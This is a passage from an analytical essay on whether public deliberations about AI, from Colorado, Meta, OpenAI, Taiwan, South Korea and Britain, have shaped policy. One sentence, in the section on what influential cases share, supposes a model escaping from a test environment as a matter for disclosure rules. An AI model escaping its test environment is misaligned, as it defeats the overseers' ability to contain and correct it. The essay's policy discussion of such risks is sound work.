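The governor therefore wanted a different law more than a year before the poll, and a deadline was approaching regardless of what the participants thought. The poll could still have affected the details. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the old law regulated "high-risk" AI systems, while the new one covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. The new law requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. The poll's participants also discussed consumer rights, so overlap between the poll and the new law would be easy to find.

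To show that the poll influenced the new law, someone would need to find a clause that the working group added or kept because of the poll. Without such a clause, the only evidence of influence is the timing. The law is due to take effect in January 2027, but a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, which gives the company a way to affect the law that the 52 Coloradans in the poll did not have.

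### When the sponsor is the company

A technology company that runs a forum on its own products can act on the result immediately. This makes company forums a useful test of whether deliberation changes policy, because a company can't blame inaction on parliament, the budget or a coalition partner, as governments often do.

Meta's third Community Forum, in October 2024, brought together about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to consider AI agents. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports their views on 19 proposals. They preferred an agent to remember their past behaviour only if they had actively chosen this, and didn't want Meta to make it the default or ask them only once. They wanted agents to report completed tasks to users, and were more willing to let an agent help with a personal relationship if the other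 person knew about it.

These preferences are clear and practical, and Meta could have adopted or rejected each one. The account by CDDRL, the Stanford centre whose Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the forum with Meta, lists no change that Meta made in response. It reports that participants used AI more after the forum. In Turkey, the share who had used it rose from nearly 70% to 84%, and in several countries people also became much more positive about AI's benefits. Learning is good in itself, but these results also seem useful for Meta's marketing.

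OpenAI gave each of the ten teams in its Democratic Inputs programme $100,000, but it didn't promise to follow what the public said. In August 2025 it published the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its own written rules for the models and said it had changed some of the rules where the two differed, though it declined other changes.

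By OpenAI's own account, the participants' answers influenced its policy, and this influence is more specific than any Stanford has reported at Meta. But the participants answered without deliberating, and OpenAI chose the questions, judged the answers and decided which disagreements mattered. OpenAI cherry-picked, but doing so openly was better than doing so secretly because critics can see what it turned down.

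### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan has the best claim that a deliberation about AI affected a law. In March 2024, scammers were using deepfakes of famous people in advertisements. The Ministry of Digital Affairs texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and brought about 450 of the people who volunteered into an online assembly to discuss what platforms should have to do about the problem. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has said that one small group suggested making a platform that runs an unverified scam advertisement liable for the victim's losses. In July 2024, the parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to verify advertisers and can make them jointly liable if they fail in their duties.

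The law closely matches the assembly's proposals and followed only four months later, and the ministry that convened the assembly also helped prepare the law. However, Taiwan had already tightened its rules on online investment advertisements in 2023, so the government was moving in this direction before the assembly met. Much of the evidence for the assembly's role also comes from Tang, who was responsible for the assembly. A reasonable guess is that it helped the government go further or faster against the objections of large platforms. But stopping scam advertisements is a very popular policy, and Font and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of proposal would have had good prospects anyway.

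South Korea has held a more general discussion of AI's effects. Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026) describes a panel of 200 people, recruited by random phone calls, that a presidential committee convened in September 2026. After ten days of reading, online lectures and questions to experts, they met for two days to discuss what a "basic society" should look like in the age of AI. A "basic society" here means a state that guarantees things like income security and basic services.

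Next, 20 of the citizens and 20 experts were to turn the panel's ideas into detailed proposals for the committee in November. The committee planned to consult ministries about the proposals and reflect them in new policies. This step is one of the better features of the design, because a detailed proposal is harder for a ministry to praise and then forget than a broad hope about AI. It also gives experts half the seats in the group that drafts the proposals.

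Half of the panel's members were aged 15 to 34, because the committee expects young people to live with AI for longer. That is about twice their share of the population aged 15 and over. For example, if 70% of younger people and 40% of older people favoured a new guaranteed income, 55% of the panel would support it, compared with about 48% of the population. The committee's reason is understandable, but anyone who describes the result as the will of the people should mention that young people were overrepresented.

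The panel was also one of three deliberations that the government's policy coordination office selected for 2026, according to the Korean news report *AI·상생·일자리…올해 '숙의공론화' 안건으로 선정* (정, 2026). The office planned to turn the results into policy recommendations by the end of the year, and a committee on public conflicts would approve the final version.

A search in early December 2026 found no published outcome. When one appears, it will be hard to interpret. Judging by its name, the sponsor, the Committee for Basic Society, presumably already wants stronger income security, so a recommendation for it would match the committee's existing wishes. A recommendation that the committee visibly dislikes would be a much better test of whether deliberation changes policy.

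### What the more influential cases share

The cases differ in who asked for the deliberation, how narrow the question was and when the answer arrived.

| Case | Who asked for it | Question | Timing | Highest result with reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French climate convention | The president | How to reach a set target | Before a climate bill | Influence on parts of the law |
| Taiwan | The digital ministry | What platforms should do about scams and deepfakes | Four months before a law | Match, with a plausible case for influence |
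| OpenAI survey | The company | How its models should behave | During regular revision of its rules | Influence on some rules, by its own account |
| South Korea | A presidential committee | What society should look like in the age of AI | Two months before proposals were due | Too early to tell |
| Meta forum, 2024 | The company | 19 proposals about AI agents | While it was developing agents | Learning |
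| People's Panel | A campaign group | How to govern AI | During the summit | Attention |

Every deliberation with a serious claim to influence had a powerful sponsor, but Meta was a powerful sponsor too, so power isn't enough. A narrow question helps because officials can tell what they would have to do. The French question was broader than Taiwan's, but a numerical target limited it. Timing also matters, as the Belgian panel found, although good timing alone did little for the Colorado poll.

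A duty to respond is the easiest of these conditions for a government to create. When a British parliamentary committee reports, the government normally has two months to reply. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, carries this deadline on its first page. A citizens' panel could ask for the same treatment. This would guarantee only attention, but ministers who have to give a reason for each refusal may find some refusals hard to justify. Font and colleagues argue that rejecting a proposal isn't necessarily undemocratic, since there may be good reasons to do so, but the public needs to hear them.

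These four features may not themselves produce influence, because a minister who already wants a policy is more likely to commission an assembly, ask it a narrow question, promise a reply and schedule it before a bill. The Spanish data are ambiguous in the same way. Proposals from exercises with facilitators, outside consultants and good information had a 45% chance of full implementation. Careful organisation may make proposals more persuasive, or the councils willing to pay for it may have been more willing to listen from the start.

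Two of the conditions also suit advanced AI risk poorly. No single government controls the development of the most capable systems, so even a powerful sponsor can act on only part of an assembly's answer. A question narrow enough for a ministry to act on may also leave out what most worries people. An assembly could usefully advise the British government on whether companies should have to tell the public within a day of a model escaping from a test environment. It would have much less chance of influencing the more important question of whether anyone should build such models.

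### Calls for a permanent seat

Some people want citizens to have a formal role that doesn't depend on a sponsor's goodwill. Recent efforts include a call from Edinburgh for a standing citizens' assembly on AI and an initiative called the Citizens' Track on AI. Landemore and Tang's proposed global assembly would go furthest.

South Korea's climate policy offers a model. According to *The citizens' assembly that is here to stay*, an article that the German campaign group Mehr Demokratie generated with AI, the country added a permanent Climate Citizens' Assembly to its climate law in April 2026. The national climate commission must take the assembly's findings into account as far as possible. Twenty citizens chosen by lot picked this year's three questions from 690 suggestions, so the government did not control the agenda.

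A standing assembly on AI would fix some of the problems described above. It could be in session when a bill arrives and could ask a government what became of last year's recommendations. Its members could raise loss of control without waiting for an organiser to schedule it. A new group could also revisit an earlier group's decisions, which might help because the technology changes every few months. But making an assembly permanent doesn't give it power over policy. The Korean climate assembly can only make recommendations, and the phrase "as far as possible" leaves the commission wide discretion.

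Citizens have so far had less of a role in international talks. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. It is for governments and "stakeholders", which in practice means organisations such as companies, universities and campaign groups, and the resolution reserves no places for citizens chosen by lot. The dialogue only weakly resembles the global body that the People's Panel recommended, and the panel can't be given much credit for it, because the UN had already appointed an advisory body on AI before the panel met.

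In early December 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for people to remain in control of AI, but his government's plans did not give citizens a role either. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a planned international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027. The agreement would have four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check their work, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

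Under this plan, the public receives information and reassurance, while others decide what the guardrails require. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind over a weekend and planned to call the head of OpenAI. Burnham has a respectable reason for leaving the decisions to ministers, which is that AI's future should be shaped by "elected governments serving the public". Voters can remove a prime minister but not an assembly. But an assembly that only gives advice takes no power from elected ministers, who already take advice from unelected companies.

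Time would limit an assembly more than money. The announcement mentions £500 million in the latest budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A large national assembly costs roughly £5 million, or one per cent of that. If an assembly started in the first week of January 2027 and took the OECD's average of 47 weeks, it would finish at the end of November, around when G20 leaders usually hold their summit and long after officials had drafted the text. To influence the compact, it would have to be much shorter or concentrate on one guardrail. A good choice would be what developers have to tell the public, and how soon, since the public needs that information.

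### Is better understanding enough?

Many organisers would say that a deliberation can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change any decisions, because members learn something, officials find out what worries people and why, and the public sees people like themselves take a hard subject seriously.

What the members learn can't by itself justify the cost of a national assembly. One that costs €3 million and has 100 members spends €30,000 on each, far more than a good evening course would cost. The case for holding one therefore depends on how it affects everyone else. Officials could learn, for example, that people care more about who answers for an AI system's mistakes than about its average accuracy. Journalists might report the members' arguments, and voters might trust those more than a company's or a campaigner's. These effects are plausible, but organisers rarely measure them, and hardly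 anyone outside a mini-public on AI seems to hear about it.

Critics reply that deliberation without power is only for show. Petit and Oleart make this charge against the Belgian panel, and Farrell suspects that some companies want to appear democratic without giving up control. Such an event can do more harm than holding none, because its sponsor can later claim that the public has had its say. For example, a government that has already decided to let companies set their own limits could cite a weekend of deliberation as evidence of consent.

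The criticism is strongest when organisers promise influence and don't deliver it. French members who had been told "without filter" had good reason to give the government 3.3 out of 10. The criticism is much weaker against the Swiss assembly, because its organiser told people that it wanted an informed debate.

Having no powerful sponsor can be an advantage when the public deliberates about advanced AI risk. Sponsors who can act on an answer tend to avoid questions whose answer they might dislike, as OpenAI did when its programmes left aside whether to build the models. An assembly like the Odyssean Institute's, to which no public authority has promised a response, can ask whether development should stop. Its members may get further with that central question than a ministry's panel would, but their report may be ignored.

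Better understanding is therefore a sufficient aim if the organisers state it before anyone accepts the invitation and test whether understanding improved. A sponsor that wants to claim more could promise in writing, before the first session, to answer every recommendation by a fixed date, and could publish its current position on the question at the same time. Members would then know what they were giving up their weekends for, and anyone could later check whether the sponsor's position had changed.
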